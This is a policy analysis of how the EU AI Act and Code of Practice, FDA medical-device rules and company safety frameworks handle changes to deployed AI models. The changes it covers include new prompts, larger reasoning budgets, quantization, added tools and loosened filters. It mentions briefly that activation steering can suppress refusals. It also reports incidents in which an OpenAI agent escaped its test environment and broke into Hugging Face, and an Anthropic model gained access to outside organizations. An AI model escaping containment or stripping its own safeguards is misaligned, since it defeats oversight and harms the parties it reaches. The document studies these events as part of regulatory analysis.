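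### One third of the original training

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training computation as an indicator of such a change. The company generally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

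Take a model with 200 billion weights, trained on 25 trillion tokens. A standard estimate allows six operations per weight per token, so the training took:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ operations

The original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, three times the threshold for systemic risk. A bank that trains the model further would become a provider if it used a third of that amount, or 10²⁵ operations, which would take about 8.3 trillion tokens. Training on a billion tokens of its own documents uses 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or one part in 25,000 of the original. If the bank did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the guidelines would instead set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵, which the bank would reach at about 2.8 trillion tokens. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

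If the bank leaves the weights alone and rewrites the prompt, adds a search tool or raises the reasoning budget, it uses no training computation and gets no closer to the one-third threshold, however heavily it uses the model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight per token, so an answer with 40,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. A service that gave 100 million such answers a day would use more than 10²⁵ operations in a week, and more than the original training used in 19 days.

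Quantization leads to the same result. If the original provider quantizes the model, the result is, under the guidelines, the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle. The one-third test applies when an outside host does it, but converting the weights takes little or no further training.

Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's argument that the rule may miss techniques that alter behaviour substantially with negligible computation. Their examples are knowledge editing, which changes what a model has learned about a particular subject, and activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals while it runs. Someone could use steering to suppress a model's refusals, which might change the systemic risk significantly, the Commission's own test, while barely increasing the training computation.

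The criticism applies even more strongly to prompts and tools, which use no training compute. In the Commission's defence, a company can check the one-third rule with a short calculation, and the rule keeps thousands of small firms from becoming model providers by accident. The guidelines also call the figure "indicative", so the Commission has some room to depart from it. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. A company that relied on this page could reasonably conclude that no change of configuration would make it a model provider.

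### Ord's argument about inference

A training threshold works as a filter only if training computation roughly determines what a model can do. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued early on that this link was weakening. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

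effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference would then score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform about as well as a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. That is a hundred times the EU threshold, even though the model's own training compute is below it. By the same rule, the fourth sample change, a tenfold reasoning budget, has the same effect as about five times as much training. It would lift a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, to the level of one trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above it.

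Ord adds that many ways of using more inference reach a plateau, after which further increases don't help, and that raising the plateau takes substantial research. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the computation might waste most of it. But Ord expected the plateaus to rise quickly, and noted that OpenAI's o3 had made use of 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

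In AISI's more recent measurements, extra tokens soon stopped helping with medical conversations but kept helping with cyberattacks, which supports both the argument and the qualification. The 0.7 is therefore at best an average over tasks that benefit very differently from extra tokens, and Ord warns against relying on it too heavily. The argument is strongest for long tasks whose results a model can check, such as hacking.

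Adding inference to the threshold would not be simple because, as Ord explains, the present rule aims to regulate dangerous objects, while a combined threshold would depend on how somebody was using the object. One workaround would be a lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. Ord concedes that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear cut-offs.

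The flaw matters mainly for models just below the threshold. It matters less for the largest developers, because a model already above the threshold stays in the strict regime whatever its reasoning budget.

Inference does not count towards the EU presumption that brings a model into the strict regime, but under the Code of Practice it can decide what the model's developer has to do afterwards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) includes a table of thresholds that marks three entries as "silent" on inference: the EU presumption, the 10²⁶ reporting threshold in a US executive order that has since been revoked, and the UK's emerging code of practice. This is correct for the EU presumption. The paper's broader claim, that today's rules for frontier AI as a whole depend on training compute and regulate the model as it leaves training, is wrong about the EU.

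### When a signatory has to reassess

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out these duties in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chapter contains a light and a full form of re-assessment.

Under Measure 1.2, which covers the light form of assessment, signatories run quick evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose the "trigger points" for these evaluations and justify them in their safety frameworks. They can define the points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances, meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do. A company might, for example, rerun an automated set of hacking tasks whenever it doubles the largest token budget on offer. These evaluations need not be as rigorous as the Code requires full ones to be. If the results are worrying,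 the company must widen the assessment or carry out a full one.

In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must do this before releasing a model, and again whenever Measure 7.6 requires a new version of the Model Report on those grounds or on the six-month schedule. It can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.

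Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". One such ground is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, and the measure lists further post-training, additional tools and increased inference compute as possible causes. Two of the six sample changes appear in the text almost word for word. Other grounds include serious incidents, near misses, new ways of using the model, and evidence that the original tests were misleading.

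Signatories usually have a "reasonable amount of time" to finish an update. But if the update is needed because of a deliberate model change that the signatory is going to release, the signatory must complete both the full assessment and the new report before the change reaches the market.

It would be hard for a company to argue that a higher effort setting doesn't change the model because the weights are the same. The Code's glossary treats versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of one model, so "model" already covers more than weights. The glossary's examples don't include reasoning budgets, but Measure 7.6 lists inference compute among the things that change what a model can do.

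The rule can delay a product considerably. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a systemic risk. The company must then send the new report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, within five business days of approving it. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report, but this extends only the deadline for the report, not the one for the assessment. A product team that wants to ship a tool next week therefore has a reason to want the change to be considered immaterial.

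### The six-month update

Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. They can skip it in three situations:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model is "similarly safe or safer", for every systemic risk, than a reference model with acceptable risks.

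The first exception lacks the word "materially", so even a minor change to the model's affordances rules it out. A company that adds ten minor tools, none of which matters enough to require an immediate update, therefore cannot use the exception to skip the next six-month update. That update should catch small changes that add up, though possibly months after users got them.

The second exception weakens this for companies that release models often. The new model needs its own report, but the old one may stay in use for years. The old model will probably no longer count as one of the company's most capable, in which case only the general duty in Measure 7.6 applies to it.

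### How much change is material

The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", and the signatory makes the first judgement. Companies could reasonably disagree about the same evidence. For example, models completed much longer cyber tasks when AISI raised their token budget. One company might call that an obvious material change, while another might say it had already assumed attackers would use large budgets and that its safety margin covered the difference.

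The second company could be right only if its evaluators had tested at budgets that large. The Code gives them a reason to, because they must be as skilled as likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities.

Companies could also supply the missing numbers themselves. Measure 7.2 requires each Model Report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, and if one of them occurs, that is a ground for updating the report. A company could write that its case holds for runs of up to 10 million tokens, with a named set of tools and a filter that catches at least 90% of a fixed set of dangerous prompts. Anyone could then check whether a later change broke any of these conditions. This requirement seems to me the most useful sentence in the chapter for anyone drafting a re-assessment policy, but companies have little incentive to be precise, because a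 vague list leaves them more freedom later.

### The sample changes in a chat service

Suppose a signatory to the Code trained the 200-billion-weight model above and runs its own chat service on it. The signatory tested the model only under the old settings and now makes each of the sample changes separately. None of the changes adds to the training compute count, so the table covers only the Code.

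| Sample change | Does Measure 7.6 name it? | Must the company update the report and finish a full assessment before release? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt rewritten | No | Only if the old prompt held a safeguard that the report relies on, or the model's conduct changes materially |
| Sampling setting or threshold altered | No | Rarely, unless the threshold belongs to a safety filter |
| Lower precision | No | Probably not, if refusals survive |
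| Reasoning budget raised tenfold | Yes | Arguable; yes if dangerous capabilities rise materially |
| Web or code tool added | Yes | Probably yes for a code tool, arguable for web search |
| Output filter loosened | No | Yes, if the case for accepting the risk depends on the filter |

The filter is the most surprising entry because Measure 7.6 does not mention filters. But the measure's list contains only examples, and elsewhere the Code gives filtering inputs and outputs as an example of a safety mitigation. If a company has argued that a model's knowledge of pathogens is acceptable because a filter blocks dangerous answers, loosening the filter removes part of that argument.

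Signatories must include the system prompt in the Model Report, so rewriting the prompt makes the report out of date. But a rewrite alone does not require them to update the report, so the AI Office may not see the new prompt until the next six-month version.

These answers differ from those for the CV ranker because the Code covers different harms. Every signatory must consider four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Raising a recruitment system's temperature may be a substantial modification if it makes hiring decisions erratic, but it has almost no bearing on these risks.

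### Who falls outside the Code

The Code binds only companies that sign it. In August 2025 the Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*.

A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must still assess and reduce systemic risk under Article 55 of the Act. The European Commission's guidelines describe this as continuous work, with more thorough measures before key decisions. The Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information, including about modifications. These companies are not bound, however, by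 the Code's commitment to finish a full assessment before releasing a material change.

Developers of models without systemic risk have no comparable duty. If a model took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train and its developer multiplies its reasoning budget by a hundred, the developer need only keep the model's documentation current, unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk.

The largest gap concerns companies that build on other companies' models. A start-up might pay for access to a frontier model, connect it to a code tool and let it run for days. Under the guidelines, the start-up is the provider of an AI system, not a model, so it has no Model Report to update, and the high-risk rules apply only if its product has a high-risk use. The original developer may have to update its report if the way others integrate its model changes materially, but it can do so only once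 it learns of the change.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

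The best-known requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations. The AI Office wrote to the companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews story summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk relays a report that the Office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. Serious incidents are grounds for updating a Model Report, so the answers may show how the two companies apply Measure 7.6.

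*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing.

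No public enforcement step so far concerns a new prompt, tool or effort setting in a released product. Such a case would be hard to bring because the provider holds most of the evidence. Uuk describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about their compute use and evaluation results. A provider that deems a configuration change immaterial is also making such a declaration, and to check it the AI Office would need to know which settings the provider had tested and which it was running.

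## Medical devices in the United States: new submissions and pre-authorized changes

Before each change to a medical device sold in the United States, the manufacturer has to decide whether the change needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many AI devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. For these devices, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3) by default requires a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The manufacturer may not sell the changed version until the FDA clears it.

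The rule depends on a change's possible effect and does not mention trained weights, so a new decision threshold is subject to the same test as a retrained model. The FDA argues that the broad wording allows more flexibility than a rigid list of changes would.

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to apply the rule. The guidance is not binding, but it is clear on two points that the EU AI Act leaves open. First, improvements count as much as losses, so a manufacturer that changes its software to significantly improve clinical outcomes will probably need a new 510(k). Second, if the manufacturer's risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must submit even if its routine tests then go well. If a test gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer must reconsider any earlier decision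 not to submit.

The threshold is lower for the riskiest devices, which need premarket approval (PMA). Their manufacturers generally need the FDA to approve a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, even if the effect is not significant.

When a change falls below these thresholds, the manufacturer must still test it, approve it and keep records that FDA inspectors can ask to see. This applies whether the engineers call it a patch, a hot fix or a tweak.

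### The FDA's questions for a software change

The 2017 guidance contains a flowchart, which comes down to four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device?
2. Does it only return the device to the specification that the FDA last cleared?
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does preventing such harm require a new or altered safeguard?
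4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance directly tied to the device's intended use?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the manufacturer can usually document the change and go ahead. If the answer to the third or fourth is yes, the manufacturer must usually submit a new 510(k).

The security exception covers changes such as encrypting a configuration file or asking remote users for a passcode. It would probably cover fewer changes in a product built on a language model, because a filter that blocks planted instructions may also block genuine text from a patient's record. A manufacturer that discovers such a side effect has to go on to the other questions.

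The exception for repairs depends on what the cleared specification contains. In one FDA example, laboratory software cut off a specimen's ID at an invalid character, although the specification defined how to handle such characters correctly. The manufacturer could fix the fault without a submission. In another, a badly worded requirement caused the fault, so the manufacturer had to rewrite the requirement as well as the code and continue to the third question.

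By the same logic, a manufacturer that puts back the cleared system prompt, or repairs a serving bug like those that degraded Claude in 2025, is restoring the device. If it finds the cleared prompt ambiguous and writes a better one, it is changing the specification. It can tell these cases apart only if it recorded the exact prompt and settings that the FDA cleared.

For the third question, the FDA gives two versions of an example about a surgical robot. The robot stops if its position sensors disagree by more than a set threshold, and false alarms interrupt surgeons. In both versions, the manufacturer changes the sensor thresholds to reduce false alarms. In the first, it widens the limit on how far the instrument's tip may move after a fault. Its own analysis finds the new limit safe, but the change still needs a new 510(k) because it alters a safeguard against serious harm. In the second,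 the manufacturer improves how the software calculates movement and keeps the old limit, so the change does not need a new 510(k) under the third question.

Two examples about laboratory speed illustrate the fourth question. One manufacturer processes samples 20% faster by shortening the chemical reaction, which could affect the result, so the change needs a new 510(k). Another gains 5% by moving samples to the machine sooner, which does not affect the measurement. Serving a model at lower numerical precision is more like the first case, because it changes the computation that produces the answer.

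The guidance also covers changes to a device's underlying software, such as a new compiler or library. Manufacturers have to judge how complex the change is and look for unintended effects. Under the guidance, a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims stay the same.

The guidance's treatment of software failures fits language models poorly. It states that these failures tend to be systematic, so manufacturers cannot determine their probability with traditional statistics. If manufacturers also cannot estimate the overall probability of harm, it recommends judging the risk by severity alone. But a language model can fail on one run and succeed on the next, and its manufacturer can estimate the failure rate by sampling. Judging by severity alone would treat an error that occurs in one answer out of ten the same as one that occurs in one out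 of a million.

The guidance deals more directly with small changes that add up. The manufacturer has to compare each new version with the device the FDA last cleared, not just with the previous version. If it makes several changes at once, it has to assess them separately and together.

### A threshold example

A device may need a new review even if its model is unchanged. Suppose software checks 10,000 scans for a disease that 2% of the patients have, so 200 have it and 9,800 do not. The manufacturer then lowers the threshold for flagging a scan. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software flags, rises from 90% to 95%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag, falls from 92% to 85%.

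| Result for 10,000 scans | Old threshold | New threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 180 | 190 | +10 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| False alarms | 784 | 1,470 | +686 |
| All alarms | 964 | 1,660 | +696 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 18.7% | 11.4% | About −7 points |

At the new threshold, the software finds half of the cases it used to miss, but it raises about 69 extra false alarms for each additional case it finds. If only misses and false alarms matter, the new threshold is better only if missing a case does more harm than 69 false alarms. This could be true of a brain bleed, where a false alarm takes a minute of a radiologist's time. It is much less likely for a slow-growing tumour, where a false alarm can lead to a biopsy.

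A test of the model alone would not detect the change. The area under the ROC curve, a common summary of a classifier's accuracy, depends only on how well the model's scores separate sick patients from healthy ones. Changing the threshold does not change the scores, so the area stays the same.

Whether the change is worthwhile also depends on where a hospital uses the software. If 20% of patients had the disease, the new threshold would find 100 more cases in 10,000 scans and raise 560 more false alarms, or fewer than six for each extra case. The same threshold could therefore suit a specialist clinic but produce more false alarms than a screening programme could handle.

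The FDA's closest example is an alarm for life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. The manufacturer improves the detection algorithm, which changes its sensitivity and specificity, and the FDA concludes that the change needs a new 510(k). The FDA doesn't specify whether anyone retrained a model, and its reasoning doesn't depend on that. A threshold change as large as the one in the table would almost certainly need a new submission too, unless the FDA had already authorized it.

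### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer can get such authorization in advance with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Congress created the legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA has approved or cleared a plan, the manufacturer can make changes consistent with it without submitting the new 510(k) or PMA supplement they would otherwise need. A device with a PMA must also remain safe and effective after the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A plan cannot take a device outside its intended use.

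The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a new edition in August 2025, which appears to be the latest. The summary of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the three parts of a plan from the earlier edition. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, list its other contents, including a decision flowchart, rules on labelling and example scenarios, all of which the earlier edition also had. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts in detail:

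- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. It also states whether the change will be automatic or manual, and whether it will apply to every device or only at some sites.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model where necessary, test the result and release the update. It includes pass marks chosen in advance.
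- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect each other, and what they do in combination.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device submission and must be satisfied with every change in it. It recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot resolve a problem with the plan, the manufacturer can withdraw it, and the FDA may still authorize the device without it.

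In one of the FDA's scenarios, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's. This is a non-inferiority test with the margin set before the data exist. The retrained model passes, so the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases the model without a new submission.

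In the same scenario, the manufacturer later finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. This would be useful to doctors, but the plan did not cover this ability or a way to test it, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission before claiming it.

If a change is not in the plan, the manufacturer goes back to the default rule and asks whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If the manufacturer makes a planned change without following the protocol, the change will probably need a new submission, because plans contain only changes that would otherwise need one. For example, the maker of a ventilator tool retrained its model as planned, but had to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. The FDA says this change needs a new submission.

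If a change fails its tests, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out, unless it can trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan and test again. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the FDA to seek a seizure or an injunction. A manufacturer will generally also need a new submission to loosen a pass mark, so it cannot simply do so after seeing the results.

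### Which configuration changes a plan could cover

Most of the FDA's scenarios involve retraining, but the guidance does not limit plans to it. Its questions for manufacturers include whether each change needs retraining. One scenario extends a skin-lesion tool to more smartphones, and the guidance lists updates to operating systems and cloud infrastructure among the changes that may suit a plan. The December 2024 text does not mention system prompts, retrieval stores or replacing the underlying language model, so what follows about them is inferred.

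**Thresholds** fit such a plan best. Under the guidance, manufacturers should explain how they will make sure that a gain in sensitivity does not cause an unacceptable loss of specificity, and the threshold controls this trade-off. A plan could permit any threshold that keeps sensitivity at 90% or more and specificity at 88% or more on a fresh test set. The change in the table above would fail because its specificity is 85%. A plan can also allow different settings at different sites if it explains which local conditions justify them. One such condition could be the share of patients who have the disease.

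**Prompts** are harder to cover in a plan because a plan has to be specific. As with the CV ranker, a manufacturer could freeze the most important instructions and permit edits to the rest, such as those about report layout. It could also submit two or three exact wordings with a test for each. Small layout edits may not need a plan, since plans are only for changes that would otherwise require a submission.

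**Retrieval updates** can require a new reference standard. Suppose a device draws on a store of clinical guidelines, and its plan provides for a quarterly update followed by a fixed set of test questions. When a guideline changes, the right answers to some of those questions change too. In the ventilator scenario, an unplanned change of reference standard took the manufacturer outside its plan, so a workable plan for retrieval would have to cover who revises the test answers and how.

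**Replacing the base model** is the least promising case for pre-authorization. The guidance allows a plan to include changes to a model's architecture if the manufacturer explains and justifies each one, but a manufacturer that rents a language model cannot do this for a successor that its supplier has not yet built. An example in the 2017 guidance, in which a supplier updates an oxygen sensor and the manufacturer of the monitor needs no new 510(k), is a weak comparison. The sensor's specifications for collecting and processing data stayed the same, whereas a new language model can behave differently on almost any input.

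An authorized plan containing one of these changes would be better evidence than any reading of the guidance. As reported in the trade press, the main published survey of authorized plans does not identify one, because it counts the parts each plan has but does not sort the planned changes by type.

### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

Few manufacturers use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a study in *JAMA Health Forum* by Patryk Dabek of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues. Of the 794 AI devices they found that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, 43 (5.4%) had a plan. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023.

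Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and conclude that there must be unidentified barriers. The figure may also be low because some manufacturers rarely change their devices or judge their changes too small to need a submission. The study covers devices authorized both before and after the FDA's final guidance, so use may still grow.

The study also looked for four elements in each plan:

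| Element | Share of plans that reported it |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The gaps probably reflect what the available documents leave out, not what the FDA received, since the FDA would be unlikely to authorize a plan with no list of modifications. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but it lets manufacturers withhold trade secrets, and a manufacturer could well argue that the text of a system prompt is a trade secret. Afdideh and colleagues cite audits of older and current FDA submissions that found a persistent lack of transparency, including missing details that outsiders would need to evaluate a model's reliability and how it had changed.

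The public may know even less about what happens after authorization. The manufacturer records each planned change in its own files and does not send the FDA a new submission for it. If the manufacturer later makes a submission for another reason, it should summarize the changes so far, but the FDA does not intend to review their adequacy again.

Users depend on the manufacturer to tell them when a device changes. Among the plans that explained how users would be told, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on messages in the software itself, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes. Over half used more than one method. If a plan relies on the labelling alone, a radiologist who does not reread the instructions may miss the change.

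### The sample changes in a chest X-ray device

Suppose the FDA has cleared a device that scores chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung and flags every scan above 0.5. A language model then drafts a report for the radiologist, and a filter withholds any draft that contradicts the score. The device has no plan, and its manufacturer makes each of the sample changes separately. The table gives the most likely answers under the 2017 guidance. The answers in the last column are inferences from the guidance on plans.

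| Sample change | Question that matters most | New 510(k)? | Could a plan have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt rewritten | Risks and clinical performance | Probably no for tone alone; yes if it changes which findings the draft reports | Only for specific wordings or sections |
| Temperature raised from 0.2 to 0.8 | Clinical performance | Probably yes, because drafts for the same scan could differ | Perhaps, with a tested range and a clinical reason |
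| Threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.3 | Clinical performance | Yes, if sensitivity or specificity could move significantly | Yes, with minimum values for both |
| Precision lowered to 4 bits | Clinical performance | Arguable | Probably, if accuracy has to stay within a margin |
| Reasoning budget raised tenfold | Clinical performance | Probably yes if the aim is much better reports; otherwise arguable | Probably, up to a tested limit |
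| Web search added | New risks | Yes, if a wrong or planted source could lead to serious harm | Only for a specific tool, within the intended use |
| Output filter loosened | Safeguards | Yes, if the filter prevents serious harm | Difficult |

Under the workable reading of the EU test, a vendor that lowers the precision of its CV ranker could rely on a careful comparison of the two versions. A device manufacturer in the United States must instead first judge whether such a change *could* significantly affect performance. If the manufacturer decides that it could, a clean result in routine testing does not reverse that judgement. In practice, the manufacturer will probably run some experiments before making the judgement, and the guidance does not draw a sharp line between experiments that inform it and routine tests that confirm it.

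If the manufacturer wants a plan for lower precision, it can point to a similar scenario in which the maker of an optical imaging system retrains its software to find lesions faster. That maker's plan permits the change as long as sensitivity and specificity do not fall below a set level. Quantization also aims to save time, and the same limits would suit it.

Because the rule counts improvements, a manufacturer that expects a larger reasoning budget to produce much better reports probably needs a new 510(k) for that reason alone, which may discourage it from making a helpful change. The argument for the rule is that manufacturers can be wrong about what counts as an improvement. In the threshold example, a company that looked only at sensitivity would have reported an improvement.

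Loosening the filter is difficult to include in a plan because the FDA wants plans to contain changes intended to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. A manufacturer might meet this condition by showing that the filter withholds many correct drafts and that a looser setting would release them without letting through more of the dangerous ones.

### Generative devices

The FDA wrote most of its guidance on device changes with classifiers and measuring instruments in mind. On August 18, 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026) and asked for comments on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. The agency received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

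The paper proposes sorting devices along two axes, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes as how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, supports the approach but wants the FDA to refine it.

The two axes would suit configuration changes fairly well, because a device can move along either one without a change to its weights. A model that answers patients' questions becomes more independent if its manufacturer connects it to a tool that orders drugs. A new prompt that extends the model's advice from colds to chest pain makes its errors more dangerous. But a discussion paper is not binding, so the 2017 questions still apply to generative devices.

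The FDA may issue more guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. In August 2024, the FDA proposed extending its advice on predetermined change control plans to devices without AI, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists the final version among the agency's priorities for 2026. The IMDRF, an international group of regulators, has published its own guidance on these plans for software. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* describes that guidance as an attempt to harmonize national rules.

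### Software outside FDA oversight

These rules apply only to software that is legally a device, which depends on whether it is intended for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. A general chat assistant usually is not a device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. Congress has also excluded some software that supports doctors' decisions. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes a recent relaxation of oversight for tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently.

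A configuration change could take a product across this boundary. Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that recommends antibiotics. The tool is exempt because it lists its reasons and quotes the guidelines it used, so a doctor can check them. After complaints that the answers are too long, the company rewrites the system prompt so that the tool gives only a drug name and dose. The model is the same and its recommendations may be just as good, but doctors can no longer review the basis for them. The tool may now be a device that needs FDA authorization.

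A manufacturer with a cleared device must put every software change through a formal procedure. The maker of an exempt tool has no such duty under device law, so it may treat a new prompt as a style edit and could easily miss a change that calls for re-assessment.

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarizes the proposal as regulating these models, but not as commercial devices. Such a framework would need its own rule for changes, since a hospital that runs its own model can rewrite the prompt or move the threshold at any time.

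## Frontier developers: company safety frameworks and US state laws

Unlike medical device manufacturers, who must apply a regulator's rule, the developers of the most capable AI models mostly write their own rules, in frontier safety frameworks, and decide for themselves whether a change meets them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027. The research organization GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks were a foundation for the California and New York laws and the EU AI Act, so laws can inherit gaps in the companies' rules.

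### Anthropic's move from triggers to a calendar

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, required a full round of testing for any new or existing model that was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through the full tests. One of the two ways to meet this condition was a fourfold gain in *effective compute*, meaning that the model improved on the relevant tasks as much as it would have with four times the training computation.

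Under the other trigger, Anthropic had to test again once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model, and a footnote gave better prompting and agent scaffolding as examples. Anthropic based this trigger on time because it could not reliably measure how much such improvements added. It had previously tested every three months, but found that this pushed its teams to test often instead of improving their methods.

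Under Ord's rule of thumb, increasing inference about 7.2-fold is worth as much as increasing training fourfold. A tenfold increase in the reasoning budget would therefore have passed Anthropic's fourfold threshold. But Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pre-training, so it would probably have missed a new effort setting on a finished model. A full test would then have waited until the six-month deadline, unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, ordered one sooner.

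Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped both triggers. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each new model. The report covers every model the company offers to the public, and some that it uses only internally, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It sets out what each model can do, how it behaves, which safeguards are in place and why Anthropic accepts the remaining risk.

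Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research. Both duties apply to new or newly dangerous models, and adding a code tool to a model already on sale does not clearly count as releasing a model. Even if it did, Anthropic would need to publish an analysis only if the upgraded model was significantly more capable than its best one. A cheaper model that only matched the best one would not need an analysis until the next Risk Report.

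A different rule applies to safeguards. Once a Risk Report has described a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report. It also commits to "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The company can therefore loosen a filter before explaining the change. For example, if a report published on July 31 describes safeguards as of July 1 and Anthropic loosens a filter on July 2, the public may not find out until the next report at the end of January, almost seven months later.

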